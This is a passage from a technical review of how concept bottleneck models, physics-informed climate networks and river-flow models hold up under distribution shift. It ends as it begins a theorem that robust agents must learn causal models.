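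The bottlenecks differ in where their concepts come from. The post-hoc model uses the same 112 attributes for birds as Koh and colleagues did. The label-free model uses lists of concept names, which CLIP matches to images. The third, DCBM, uses groups of similar image fragments that nobody named in advance, so it is the weakest test of human-specified variables. These are the accuracies in percent, with corrupted images at the middle of five levels of severity:

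| Model | Everyday objects (ImageNet), clean | Everyday objects, corrupted | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| Linear classifier, no bottleneck | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |

The linear classifier, which uses the same embeddings, was more accurate than every bottleneck in all four columns. Compared with it, the bottlenecks lost 4 to 10 points in predictive accuracy and 3.5 to 24 points in robustness. On everyday objects, the accuracy of two bottlenecks fell slightly less under shift than the linear classifier's, but only because it started lower.

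The drop in accuracy is partly due to the models' mathematics. The label-free and post-hoc models calculate each concept's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, then each class's score as a weighted sum of the concept scores. Each class's score is therefore also a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so a linear classifier can reproduce any such bottleneck exactly. For everyday objects, the concept layer is wider than the embedding, with 4,589 concepts compared to 512 numbers. The models are constrained instead by a training penalty that sets about 99 percent of the final weights to zero.

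This also means high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that even random projections, which have no meaning, can reach competitive accuracy when they replace the concepts.

### Where the damage occurs

At the highest severity, corrupted embeddings still pointed in much the same direction as the clean ones, with an average similarity of about 0.72, where 1 is identical. But the highest-scoring concept changed in 82 to 91 percent of images of everyday objects and 89 to 100 percent of bird images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the damage shows mainly in the concept layer.

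Their example is a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo with random missing pixels. DCBM's score for the leading concept fell only from 0.00066 to 0.00058. But scores for that concept normally have a standard deviation of just 0.00003, and the model divides by this number before making its prediction. The score therefore fell from 4.4 to 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the model identified the bird as an American egret.

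The concept layer seems to account for only part of the lost accuracy. On everyday objects, the linear classifier, which has no concept layer, lost 23.0 points to corruption, slightly more than the 22.3 that the label-free and post-hoc models each lost. Most of the loss there would evidently have happened without a bottleneck. On birds, the linear classifier lost 22.3 points and the bottlenecks lost between 26.9 and 40.7, so the concept layer does seem to have increased the loss. A change in the highest-scoring concept is not always harmful. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the cockatoo image, the concepts changed order but the model still recognised the bird. They say that their measurements don't determine how much of the lost accuracy each stage caused.

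Removing the least stable concepts helped somewhat. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's score changed under corruption, kept the concepts whose scores changed least, and retrained the final layer. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points for everyday objects and 1.8 to 9.5 points for birds, while removing the same number of concepts at random never helped. Even then, no bottleneck matched the linear classifier. As with causal features in tabular data, it helped to measure which variables were stable rather than assume that sensible ones would be.

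### Why the results disagree

The two bird studies used the same collection of photographs, and in one comparison the same 112 attributes. The attributes raised accuracy by about 14 points when the backgrounds changed and lowered it by 8 points when the images were corrupted. The choice of comparison model does not explain the difference. Yang and colleagues also tested a linear classifier on a frozen network, and KnoBo's robustness gain over it was still 28.1 points on X-rays and 18.4 on skin images.

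The explanation lies in the two links that a bottleneck depends on, from the image to the named variables and from those variables to the outcome. The kinds of shift affect them differently:

| Shift | Misleading cue in the training images | Image to named variables | Named variables to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled backgrounds | Yes | Weakened | Intact |
| Reversed medical cue | Yes | Mostly intact if detectors learned from other images | Mostly intact |
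| Noise and blur | No | Badly damaged | Intact |

A red wing indicates the same species on a forest path, in a coffee shop or in a blurred photograph. In the shuffled-background test, the ordinary network had also learned to rely on backgrounds, which the bottleneck could prevent. Adding noise to the test images does not make any cue learned from the clean training images misleading, so the bottleneck has no advantage there to offset its drawbacks. Its predictions also depend on fine details, such as leg colour, that noise can hide.

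KnoBo did well partly because its detectors were never trained on the images with the cue, so they could not learn to rely on it. But *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that if detectors are trained on outside images that differ too much from the ones the model will classify, they may no longer recognise the concepts they are named after.

The link from variables to outcome can fail too, when the list of variables includes the misleading cue. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives an extreme example. Most of the beds in its training photographs have cats on them, while those in the test photographs have dogs, and "cat" is one of the named concepts. When the researchers deleted that concept from a trained linear bottleneck, its accuracy on beds fell to zero, because it had recognised beds entirely by their cats.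 People can see "cat" on the list and object to it, which they couldn't do with an ordinary network, but the bottleneck alone did not stop the model from relying on it.

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, found both kinds of failure in a post-hoc bottleneck. Under noise, the bottleneck was not reliably more robust than classifiers that used the embedding directly. When objects or backgrounds changed, its accuracy fell further, to below that of those classifiers. The researchers also describe a third possible failure, in which the concept list omits something the new conditions require and no choice of f can make the predictions consistent.

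Their remedy uses unlabelled images from the new conditions to adjust the concept detectors until the scores for each predicted class resemble those from training. It then adjusts the final layer, and finally adds concepts learned from the same images. This raised accuracy by up to 28 percent and brought the bottleneck roughly level with the direct classifiers. However, no one specified the added concepts in advance.

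## What happens when information can go around the named variables

People can rarely name everything in an image that matters for the outcome. A model that uses only an incomplete list of concepts loses accuracy, so many designers add a bypass that lets other information from the image reach the prediction. This usually recovers the lost accuracy on familiar images. But it can also stop a person from fixing the model's predictions on unfamiliar images, because correcting the concepts doesn't correct the information that goes through the bypass.

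Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when its list of named attributes is incomplete. They trained a strict bottleneck, one with no deliberate bypass, to identify 50 species of animal from 85 attributes. Its accuracy was 87.5 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for an ordinary network. When they kept only nine randomly chosen attributes, including "stripes", "flippers" and "solitary", the bottleneck's accuracy fell to 76.3 percent. On 200 species of bird, cutting the list from 112 attributes to 22 lowered its accuracy from 71.0 to 56.5 percent, while the ordinary network stayed at about 71 percent because it doesn't need the attributes.

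### How information gets around the concepts

The most direct bypass is a residual connection, a second predictor that uses the image directly, like the one in the earlier X-ray tests. A *hybrid* bottleneck does much the same by adding units with no assigned meaning alongside the named ones.

*Concept embedding models* let extra information pass through the concepts themselves. For "stripes", the network computes two vectors from the image instead of a single number. Each vector has perhaps 16 numbers, and one represents the animal with stripes, the other without. The network then mixes the two according to how likely stripes are. The vectors can hold anything about the image that helps identify the animal. With only 22 attributes, this model identified 74.4 percent of the birds, 18 percentage points more than the strict bottleneck.

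Even a single number per concept can carry extra information. A person labels an animal as striped or not, but the network's score might be 0.81 for one species and 0.86 for another, and the final layer can learn to use the difference. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* separates leakage of information that no named concept covers from leakage between concepts, where one concept's score contains information about another. Long concept lists make both kinds more likely. One earlier bottleneck used about 50 concepts for each of ten kinds of object, although other researchers recommend about five. A linear final layer also increases leakage when the true relation isn't linear, because correlated concepts can then compensate for the poor fit.

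The results from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues contain a likely sign of leakage. When they replaced all nine of the strict bottleneck's estimates with the true values, its accuracy on clean animal photographs fell from 76.3 to 69.6 percent. True values should be more useful than estimates, unless the estimates contained something else as well. (Part of the drop may have a duller cause. The final layer learned from soft scores, so it may handle exact zeros and ones less well.)

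### Correcting concepts in noisy photographs

To see what concept correction does under a shift, the same researchers trained models on clean images and added noise to the test images, setting up to 10 percent of the colour values to their maximum or minimum. The noise was devastating. With the full list of attributes, the strict bottleneck's accuracy on birds fell from 71.0 to 14.4 percent, and the embedding model's from 76.7 to 9.7. The researchers then corrected the concepts in random order. These are the accuracies in percent once every concept was correct:

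| Task and number of named concepts | Concepts alone | Strict, clean or noisy | Hybrid, clean | Hybrid, noisy | Embedding, clean | Embedding, noisy | Gated, clean | Gated, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 93.3 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Birds, 22 | 87.6 | 79.6 | 87.5 | 24.3 | 92.1 | 44.6 | 96.6 | 90.4 |
| Animals, 85 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 44.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
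| Animals, 9 | 76.4 | 69.6 | 92.4 | 28.6 | 96.7 | 35.5 | 98.5 | 83.7 |
| Everyday objects, 143 | 91.3 | 89.3 | 83.6 | 55.2 | 90.6 | 75.3 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| Faces, 6 | 54.8 | 40.2 | 36.4 | 10.9 | 54.8 | 11.8 | 69.2 | 62.5 |

"Concepts alone" is a separate classifier that receives the true concepts but not the image. The gated model is the researchers' own design, described below.

After full correction, the strict bottleneck's prediction no longer depends on the image, so it does equally well on clean and noisy images. The 112 attributes that a person supplies for each bird nearly identify its species, so the model's 98 percent accuracy on birds is less impressive than it looks.

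The models with a bypass recovered much less when the list of attributes was short. On the animals with nine attributes, the embedding model was right 96.7 percent of the time on clean photographs and 35.5 percent on noisy ones, even though it was given the same correct attributes for both. A user would do far better to ignore the noisy photograph and use only the attributes. On the animals with 85 attributes, the hybrid model lost almost no accuracy, probably because its extra units had little to add to such a complete list, but the embedding model still lost more than half of its accuracy. Training an embedding model with simulated corrections raised its accuracy on the noisy nine-attribute animals to only 42.1 percent.

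Whether the bypass is worth having depends on how often conditions change and whether anyone will correct the concepts. With full correction on the nine-attribute animals, the embedding model is 27 points more accurate than the strict bottleneck on clean images and 34 points less accurate on noisy ones. The strict bottleneck is more accurate on average if more than 44 percent of images are noisy. For the birds with 22 attributes, the threshold is 26 percent. Without any correction, the embedding model was slightly more accurate on both tasks even under noise, so the bypass reduced accuracy only when concepts were corrected on noisy images.

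### Why the corrections don't get through

In a strict bottleneck, correcting "stripes" replaces the network's estimate with a constant, such as 1. In an embedding model, the same correction selects the "has stripes" vector, which the network has computed from the noisy photograph. The final layer then receives vectors unlike those it learned from. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors and found that those from clean and noisy images formed separate clusters, even after correcting every concept. They call the effect *leakage poisoning*.

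The researchers argue that designers want two conflicting things. A model's accuracy shouldn't depend on how complete the list of concepts is, and a corrected model should do at least as well as the best classifier that knows only the corrected values. To make up for missing concepts, the model has to keep using information from the image after a correction, but for corrections to be reliable, it has to drop that information when the image is unfamiliar. The researchers infer this trade-off from their experiments rather than prove it, but it is hard to see how a model could avoid it without some way to recognise unfamiliar images.

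Their gated model, MixCEM, uses the network's own uncertainty for this purpose, because they found that concept estimates were less certain on noisy images. Each concept has a fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for every image. The model adds to each a vector that it computes from the image:

concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × vector from the image

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is its entropy in bits, which is 0 when the estimate is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The image's vector has a weight of 0.92 at p = 0.99, 0.53 at p = 0.9, and only 0.12 at p = 0.7. During training, the researchers also randomly drop the image's vectors and penalise the model's errors when it has only the fixed vectors and the true concepts. This pushes as much useful information as possible into the fixed vectors.

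The design worked well in their tests. On both short lists, the corrected model was more accurate on noisy images than a classifier that knew only the concepts, so it still used information from the photographs. It also needed fewer corrections. With the full list and a fifth of the attribute groups corrected, it identified 62.2 percent of the noisy bird images, compared with 38.3 percent for the strict bottleneck and 32.6 percent for the embedding model. On clean images without correction, it was never more than 1.5 points behind the embedding model. It also remained more accurate than the embedding model when the researchers blurred, shrank or rotated the images.

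But the gated model still needs a person's help to be robust, since its accuracy on the noisy birds was only 17.3 percent before any correction. An expert must also be able to see a concept to correct it, and a severe enough shift may prevent that. Nor does a misleading cue necessarily make the network uncertain. When the researchers trained models on birds with artificial backgrounds and then changed the backgrounds, the strict bottleneck with the full list of attributes was more accurate than the gated model before correction. A familiar-looking background may have kept the gate open, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the hybrid model, whose bypass has no gate, also did better than the gated model. With the short list of attributes, the gated model came out ahead.

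### A narrower bypass

Another way to limit the damage is to use the image only to choose how the model combines the concepts. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) train a small set of formulas that take only the concepts as inputs, and a selector that uses the image to pick which formula to apply. The formulas can be linear, or an algorithm can search for formulas built from operations the user permits, so an expert who finds an exponential relation implausible can rule it out. They report that several simple formulas can make up for missing concepts, and that algebraic formulas outperformed logical rules by up to 65 percent when there were many concepts.

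The number of formulas limits how much information can bypass the concepts. A choice among M formulas conveys at most log₂ M bits, so four formulas allow 2 bits, while identifying one of 200 bird species takes about 7.6. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, however, two formulas are enough to bypass the concepts completely if one always gives "yes" and the other always gives "no". Correcting the concepts also does not change the selector's choice, so a noisy image can still lead to the wrong formula, although that formula will use the right values.

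### How much of a prediction goes through the concepts

Accuracy alone is not enough to detect a bypass. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the parts of a bird photograph that showed several named attributes. The scores for some of those attributes rose when they should have fallen, and two of the four scores they display became wrong, but the model still identified the species correctly.

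One proposed "integrity" score applies to the network's filters, the units that respond to visual patterns. Filters that tend to respond together are grouped, and the score is the square root of the product of two measures: how far each group serves a single concept, and what share of each concept's filters lie in one group. On birds, a standard bottleneck scored 0.50 and an embedding model 0.36, even though both estimated the concepts correctly about 91 percent of the time. On faces, the embedding model scored slightly higher. All these figures come from a single training run.

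The integrity score describes how a network organises its evidence, not how much its predictions depend on the concepts. A network with neatly grouped filters can still pass information around the concepts. The noise experiments test dependence on the concepts more directly by correcting every concept and then changing the image, so any change in the prediction must come from information that bypassed them. On the animals with nine attributes, accuracy didn't fall for the strict bottleneck, but it fell by 15 points for the gated model, 61 for the embedding model and 64 for the hybrid.

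With real photographs, nobody knows exactly what a list of concepts leaves out. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks used the same bird dataset, whose attribute labels are noisy and partly missing. They built artificial datasets in which the researcher sets the rule that links concepts to outcome. One contains 7,680 cartoon robots, classed as Glorps or Drents by their body parts. Suppose a robot is a Glorp only if it has both a square head and knees, and each feature occurs independently in half the robots. A bottleneck given only head shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time. If it scores 90 percent, information about knees must be leaking in. The researcher could then add a shift, for example by leaving one kind of foot out of the training data.

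### Removing a concept that shouldn't be there

Correcting a concept's value can't repair a model that relies on a spurious concept, because the value may already be accurate. Someone has to remove the concept from the model. In the earlier example, the beds had cats on them in training and dogs in the test photographs, so "no cat" is the right value for the test images, yet it makes the model predict wrongly.

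Deleting "cat" from a finished model can make predictions worse, as it did when accuracy on beds fell to zero. Suppose a model calculates a score of 2 × cat + 0.5 × pillow and predicts "bed" when the score exceeds 1. Without "cat", the score can never exceed 0.5, so the model never predicts "bed", however clear the pillow. Retraining the final layer lets the weight on "pillow" grow. Removing unstable concepts and retraining also helped in the earlier tests on corrupted images. But the retrained model can still use cats as a cue if the list also contains "whiskers", or if the score for "pillow" has come to respond to cats. Removal is even less effective in a model with a bypass, which can still carry information about the cat after the concept is deleted.

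### Correcting an estimate and changing the world

Skirzyński and colleagues describe how a user can change a network's estimate of a concept, either by overwriting it or by editing the image, for instance by enhancing faint dots in a photograph of a skin lesion. Neither changes the patient's skin, so, as with the swollen knee described earlier, a model's good response to correction doesn't show that it can predict the effect of a treatment. The final layer receives the same number whether the estimate was corrected or the concept really changed, so it has to produce the same output in both cases.

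Correcting a misread concept and changing the thing it describes can call for different predictions, even when the concepts define the outcome completely. Another dataset from Skirzyński and colleagues contains images of finished Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. Correcting misread concepts is valuable here, because a network that misjudges 1 percent of them independently will reject about 24 percent of valid boards. If someone swaps two digits that share a column and a block on a valid board, two rows become wrong and everything else stays right. Swapping the digits back repairs both rows and makes the board valid again. But if a user tries to predict the effect of that repair by setting one of the two rows to "correct", the model will still reject the board, because the other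 row is still marked wrong. The model has the right variables and the right rule, but no information about how a change to one row affects another.

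## Climate and river models, where the right variables are better known

Scientists who model the atmosphere or a river can start from physics tested for more than a century, whereas people who list the features of a bird or a chest X-ray have to rely on their judgement of what matters. This knowledge has helped most in choosing a network's inputs. In one test on simulated climates, better inputs cut a network's error in a much warmer climate by about 80 percent without increasing its error in the original climate. Specifying the equations as well has usually made river models less accurate overall, even in years with floods larger than any in the training data. But imposing some physical limits has made river models' predictions about warming more believable.

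### A network moved to a warmer climate

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells roughly 100 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to represent individual storms. It therefore needs a rule for how much the small-scale activity in a column of air heats and moistens each level of it. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to act as this rule. The inputs were the temperature and humidity at each level, the surface pressure, the sunlight, and two flows of energy from the surface: sensible heat, which warms the air directly, and latent heat, which evaporating water carries upwards. The correct outputs came from simulations detailed enough to represent storms.

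The networks were trained on a climate with a surface 4°C cooler than today's and tested on one 4°C warmer. Earlier networks had failed under smaller temperature changes. One worked for 1 to 2 degrees of warming but made large errors at 4 degrees, and a network that satisfied conservation laws almost exactly still made the same kind of error.

Beucler and colleagues kept the physics out of the network itself and replaced three of its inputs.

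The first was specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Its upper limit rises almost exponentially with temperature. By a standard formula, air at 28°C can hold about 62 percent more vapour than air at 20°C. Air at 28°C and 70 percent of its limit therefore contains more vapour than air at 20°C can hold, and a network trained only on the cooler air has no such values in its training data. *Relative humidity* is the vapour content divided by this limit, so it stays almost entirely between 0 and 1 in any climate, and its distribution changes little with warming.

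Another sensible variable, the *saturation deficit* (the amount of vapour the air could still take up), did not work. At a constant relative humidity of 70 percent, it is 30 percent of the limit, so it also grows by 62 percent.

Temperature was harder to replace. Subtracting the temperature near the ground removes the shift at low altitudes, but it fails near the top of the weather layer, where temperatures hardly change as the surface warms. Beucler and colleagues instead calculated how strongly a parcel of air from near the surface would rise if it reached each level without mixing with its surroundings:

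buoyancy ≈ g × (parcel temperature − surrounding temperature) / surrounding temperature

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the parcel is at 301 kelvin and the surrounding air is at 300, the buoyancy is 0.033 metres per second squared. If both warm by 8 degrees, it falls only slightly, to 0.032. Buoyancy is also closer to the cause of the heating, since storms form when air near the surface is light enough to rise.

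The third replacement was for latent heat. Evaporation is roughly proportional to wind speed times the saturation deficit near the surface, so dividing the latent heat flow by that deficit leaves a quantity that mainly reflects wind and air density. If the deficit grows by 62 percent and the wind stays the same, evaporation also grows by about 62 percent and the ratio doesn't change. The replacement works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same rule.

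### Errors in the two climates

The table gives mean squared errors for models trained on the cold climate of a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. The regularised networks use dropout and batch normalisation, two standard methods for preventing overfitting.

| Model | Same climate | 8°C warmer | Same temperature, with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
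| Linear regression, new inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, new inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Regularised network, raw inputs | 205 | 3,225 | 258 |
| Regularised network, new inputs | 198 | 483 | 224 |

In the warmer climate, the network with raw inputs did much worse than a simple linear regression, and its error grew the longer it trained on the cold climate. Its typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) rose from 13 watts per square metre in the cold climate to 47 in the warmer one, while that of the network with the new inputs rose from 13 to 21.

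Most of that smaller rise came from the warm climate being harder to predict rather than from the shift. Even a network trained on the warm climate with the new inputs had an error of 355, only 67 below the cold-trained network's 422. For networks trained on the warm climate and tested on the cold one, the new inputs reduced the error from 386 to 199.

Switching to relative humidity reduced the error by a factor of 5 to 10 in the part of the tropics that was warmer than anywhere in the training data. The other two changes produced smaller improvements. The new inputs also gave lower errors in about 95 percent of comparisons when networks trained on both climates together, which suggests that they made the relation easier to learn as well as easier to extrapolate to a warmer climate.

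The new inputs, based on physical knowledge about warming, helped with warming but were unreliable when the geography changed. Adding continents changes much more than temperature, and in that test regularisation alone reduced the raw network's error almost as much as regularisation and the new inputs did together. In the reverse test, from a cold planet with continents to one without, the new inputs alone raised the error from 247 to 312.

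Beucler and colleagues also used some data from a warmer climate to choose the inputs, since they ranked the candidates by how well networks trained on the cold climate performed in today's. The warmest climate was still a new test, and similar improvements appeared in two other atmospheric models. However, these tests score each prediction separately, with correct inputs from a simulation. A running climate model would be a harder test because the network's errors would affect its later inputs.

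### Changing the inputs or fixing the equations

The network could still learn any relation between the new inputs and the outputs. Changing variables this way need not discard information. For example, if temperature and pressure are also inputs, a network can recover specific humidity from relative humidity. Replacing temperature with buoyancy may discard some information, because it hides much of how warm the air is. But the errors in the original climate were nearly equal, at 172 and 169, so the network lost nothing it needed there.

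A change of variables may have to discard some information to make two climates overlap. If the change is fully reversible, climates that did not overlap before will not overlap afterwards, although each variable's own range may look much more similar. The new inputs seem to help partly by removing the overall level of warmth and partly by simplifying the relation between inputs and outputs. Beucler and colleagues found that, with the raw inputs, the network's predicted heating at one level depended on conditions throughout the column. With the new inputs, it depended mainly on buoyancy and humidity near the same level.

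This remedy suits covariate shift, where the inputs change but the physics stays the same. It can't generally correct for a change in the physics. Matching each variable's distribution across climates isn't enough either. Dividing latent heat by humidity, instead of by the deficit, matched the distributions slightly better but gave worse predictions.

Fixing a model's equations constrains it more than fixing only its variables. Many river models treat a basin as a few connected stores of water, with set formulas for how each one fills and drains. If two histories of rain leave the same amounts in the stores, the model must predict the same future flow given the same later weather, even if the real river would respond differently. Like a concept bottleneck, the model loses any information that its named quantities leave out. Its fixed equations also rule out relationships that the data might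 support.

### Floods larger than any in training

River prediction is useful for measuring how much accuracy models lose by using fixed equations, because researchers have tested many kinds of model on the same American basins. The usual network is a *long short-term memory network* (LSTM), which reads a year of daily weather and updates an internal memory for each day. Researchers normally train one LSTM on hundreds of basins at once and give it data on each basin's soil, terrain and climate.

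The mass-conserving LSTM, which Hoedt and colleagues introduced in *MC-LSTM* (2021), adds a single physical law. Its memory consists of amounts of water, and each day

new storage = old storage + rain and snow − outflow

The network learns how to move water between its stores and how much to release. One store collects water that never reaches the river, mostly because it evaporates. In the original tests, the network was more accurate than any other mass-conserving river model but slightly less accurate than the ordinary LSTM.

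Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested the common belief that physical models are more reliable in extreme conditions. They trained models only on years in which a river's highest flow was of a size expected at least once every five years on average, then tested them on years with larger floods. They compared the two networks with the Sacramento model, which is built from fixed stores, and the much more detailed US National Water Model. Their main score was the *Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency*:

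1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the flow and its average)

The scores are medians across 498 basins. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. The ordinary test used separate versions of the two networks and the Sacramento model, trained on data from 1981–1995.

| Model | Score, ordinary test | Score, years with larger floods | Bias in the highest 2% of flows, years with larger floods |
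|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −20% |

(Scores tend to be higher in wet years because the flow varies more, so comparisons within a column are more useful than comparisons across one.)

The unconstrained network did best in the flood years, and its lead over the Sacramento model grew from 0.08 in the ordinary test to 0.15. Requiring the network to conserve mass didn't lower its score in the ordinary test but lowered it by 0.04 in the flood years, the opposite of what advocates of physical constraints would expect. Frame and colleagues were surprised too, since an ordinary LSTM can fail to account for the extra water in a huge storm. One possible reason for the result is that rain gauges miss some of the rain. The mass-conserving network can discard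 surplus water, but it can't release water that the gauges missed.

The Sacramento model scored a further 0.11 below the mass-conserving network. Frame and colleagues conclude that the Sacramento model's flow equations cause errors too large for faulty weather data to explain, because the mass-conserving network had to account for the same water. Some of the difference may also come from training, since they fitted the Sacramento model to each basin separately but trained the networks on all of them.

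The National Water Model did slightly better than the LSTM at predicting the peaks of floods expected once in 25 to 100 years. But its developers had calibrated it on years that included large floods, which gave it an advantage in this comparison.

### Hybrids and a ceiling on predictions

A hybrid model keeps the fixed equations but uses a neural network to set their parameters. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 531 basins with a similar split between small and large floods. An LSTM set the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, a simple model with four stores of water, and the hybrid averaged their flows. Each copy had 13 parameters, two of which could change from day to day. The median score was 0.75 for the LSTM alone, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone.

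On flood peaks alone, the three models had similar errors. The LSTM was slightly better for floods with return periods of up to 25 years, while the hybrid had slightly lower errors for the most extreme floods and could produce higher peaks. At those extremes, the two models differed by less than the variation from retraining each with a new random start, so the differences are weak evidence for either design. The hybrid's success also doesn't show that its equations are right, because its network may adjust the parameters to compensate for faults in them.

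A clearer case against the unconstrained network comes from Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. They trained an LSTM with 64 memory units on 196 Swiss basins. Each unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant, so

largest possible prediction = constant + sum of the sizes of the 64 weights

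For this network, the limit was 73 millimetres of water per day over the basin's area. The training data included a flood of 183 millimetres per day, so the network could not have reproduced the largest flood in it. Averages over ordinary days do little to reveal such a limit. The network's median score on ordinary test data was still 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a hybrid of the same type as the one above.

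Baste and colleagues then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with extreme amounts expected once in 50 to 300 years, which engineers use to design flood defences. As they increased the rain, the LSTM predicted that a smaller share of it would become river flow, although soaked ground should generally shed a larger share. The hybrid did not show this flattening. The ceiling only partly explained the LSTM's error, because the network's gates also kept much of the information about extreme rain out of its memory. More memory units and more varied training data helped but did not guarantee a realistic response.

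HBV's crude assumption that outflow is proportional to storage helps here because the model always predicts more flow when there is more water. The same assumption probably makes the model less accurate on ordinary days.

These results are compatible with those of Frame and colleagues, who defined a large flood separately for each river. A flow that is exceptional in a dry basin may be routine in a wet one, and the LSTM had trained on both. Many of the test floods were therefore probably new for their river but within the range of the LSTM's training data. The Swiss experiment went further beyond the training data, but it used invented storms, so there are no measured flows for checking either model's accuracy.

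### The effect of warming on a river

Historical records include floods, but not how the same basins behave in a climate 4°C warmer. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, added 4°C to the temperature records of 212 basins around the Great Lakes, left rain and sunlight unchanged, and compared the predicted river flows with what physics implies.

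Warming reduces river flow because more water evaporates. The upper limit on this loss is *potential evapotranspiration*, the amount that soil and plants would release if they never ran short of water. The Hamon method estimates it from temperature and day length. The Priestley–Taylor method also accounts for the available solar energy, which warmer air does little to increase. The two estimates are very similar in today's climate, but after 4 degrees of warming the Hamon estimate is about 16 percent higher. Hydrologists generally consider the Priestley–Taylor estimate more realistic, so a sound model should predict a smaller loss of flow when given that estimate.

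Wi and Steinschneider trained each model twice, once with each estimate of potential evapotranspiration. With the temperature-based estimate, average flow typically fell by 17 to 25 percent across the models. With the energy-based estimate, it typically fell by only 6 to 9 percent in three physical models, but still by 20 percent in the LSTM. The LSTM received potential evapotranspiration as an input but relied on temperature instead.

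This mistake does not reduce accuracy on historical data, where warm days are also sunny. A network trained on 531 basins across the United States made the same mistake and predicted that flow would fall by about 25 percent. Wi and Steinschneider traced the problem by comparing pairs of American basins with nearly equal rainfall. A basin 4 degrees warmer than its pair had about 20 percent less flow, but it also received about 9 percent more sunlight. Warming a basin without adding sunlight is an intervention, but the network's prediction resembles a comparison between two basins that differ in both temperature and sunlight.

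Mass conservation alone did not fix this, because the network could still send any amount of water to the store for losses. Wi and Steinschneider therefore capped the losses at potential evapotranspiration. If the network assigns 5 millimetres to that store on a day when potential evapotranspiration is 3 millimetres, the other 2 return to the river. With this cap, the predicted losses closely followed those of the physical models for both estimates.

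The cap reduced accuracy only slightly in familiar conditions. In basins left out of training, all three networks had median scores above 0.71 on the Kling–Gupta efficiency, another common measure of fit, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for physical models that used parameters from nearby basins. The cap also made the water in the loss store match satellite-based estimates of evaporation much more closely, although the network was never trained on those estimates. This is good evidence that the store had come to represent water lost from the basin.

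As in the earlier wage example, the old data fit two accounts, in this case a network that responds to temperature and one that responds to potential evapotranspiration. The cap excludes many of the wrong networks. Frame and colleagues argue correctly that a constraint can only shrink the set of relations a network can represent, so it helps only if it makes a good one easier to find, but this understates what a constraint can do here.

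The test somewhat favours the capped network, because the physical models used as the benchmark also treat potential evapotranspiration as a limit. Those models are not a reliable standard for the smallest flows, since some predicted that warming would raise them and others that it would lower them.

The cap also stops the network only from losing too much water, not from losing too little. When Wi and Steinschneider updated both the daily weather inputs and the inputs describing each basin's long-term climate, all three Great Lakes networks, including the capped one, predicted that warming would increase flow in 15 to 40 percent of basins, even with no extra rain. The national network, which had no physical constraints but had trained on a much wider range of climates, remained stable.

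## Whether models can learn the structure without being given it

The national river network suggests that varied training data can sometimes replace a built-in constraint. A robust model may therefore need causal knowledge, but people may not have to supply it. Theorists have proved that any agent that copes with a wide enough range of shifts must have a causal model. Whether training can produce such an agent depends on the data, and in the most successful experiments, people built the causal structure into the simulator that generated the data.

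### Why a robust agent needs a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a score. Someone then intervenes on the environment. The agent knows what changed but can't retrain. Its *regret* is how far its average score falls below that of the best possible policy in the new conditions.

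Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent has zero regret after every intervention in a large set, its decisions reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its score. The set includes fixing any variable at a value, shifting it by a constant, and choosing at random between such interventions. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions reveal an approximate causal model, whose errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret.

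A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent guesses whether Y is 0 or 1 and scores one point for a correct guess. Another variable, X, may influence Y. An observer who sees only the guesses wants to know p, the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 0. Suppose p is above one half, so the agent guesses 1.

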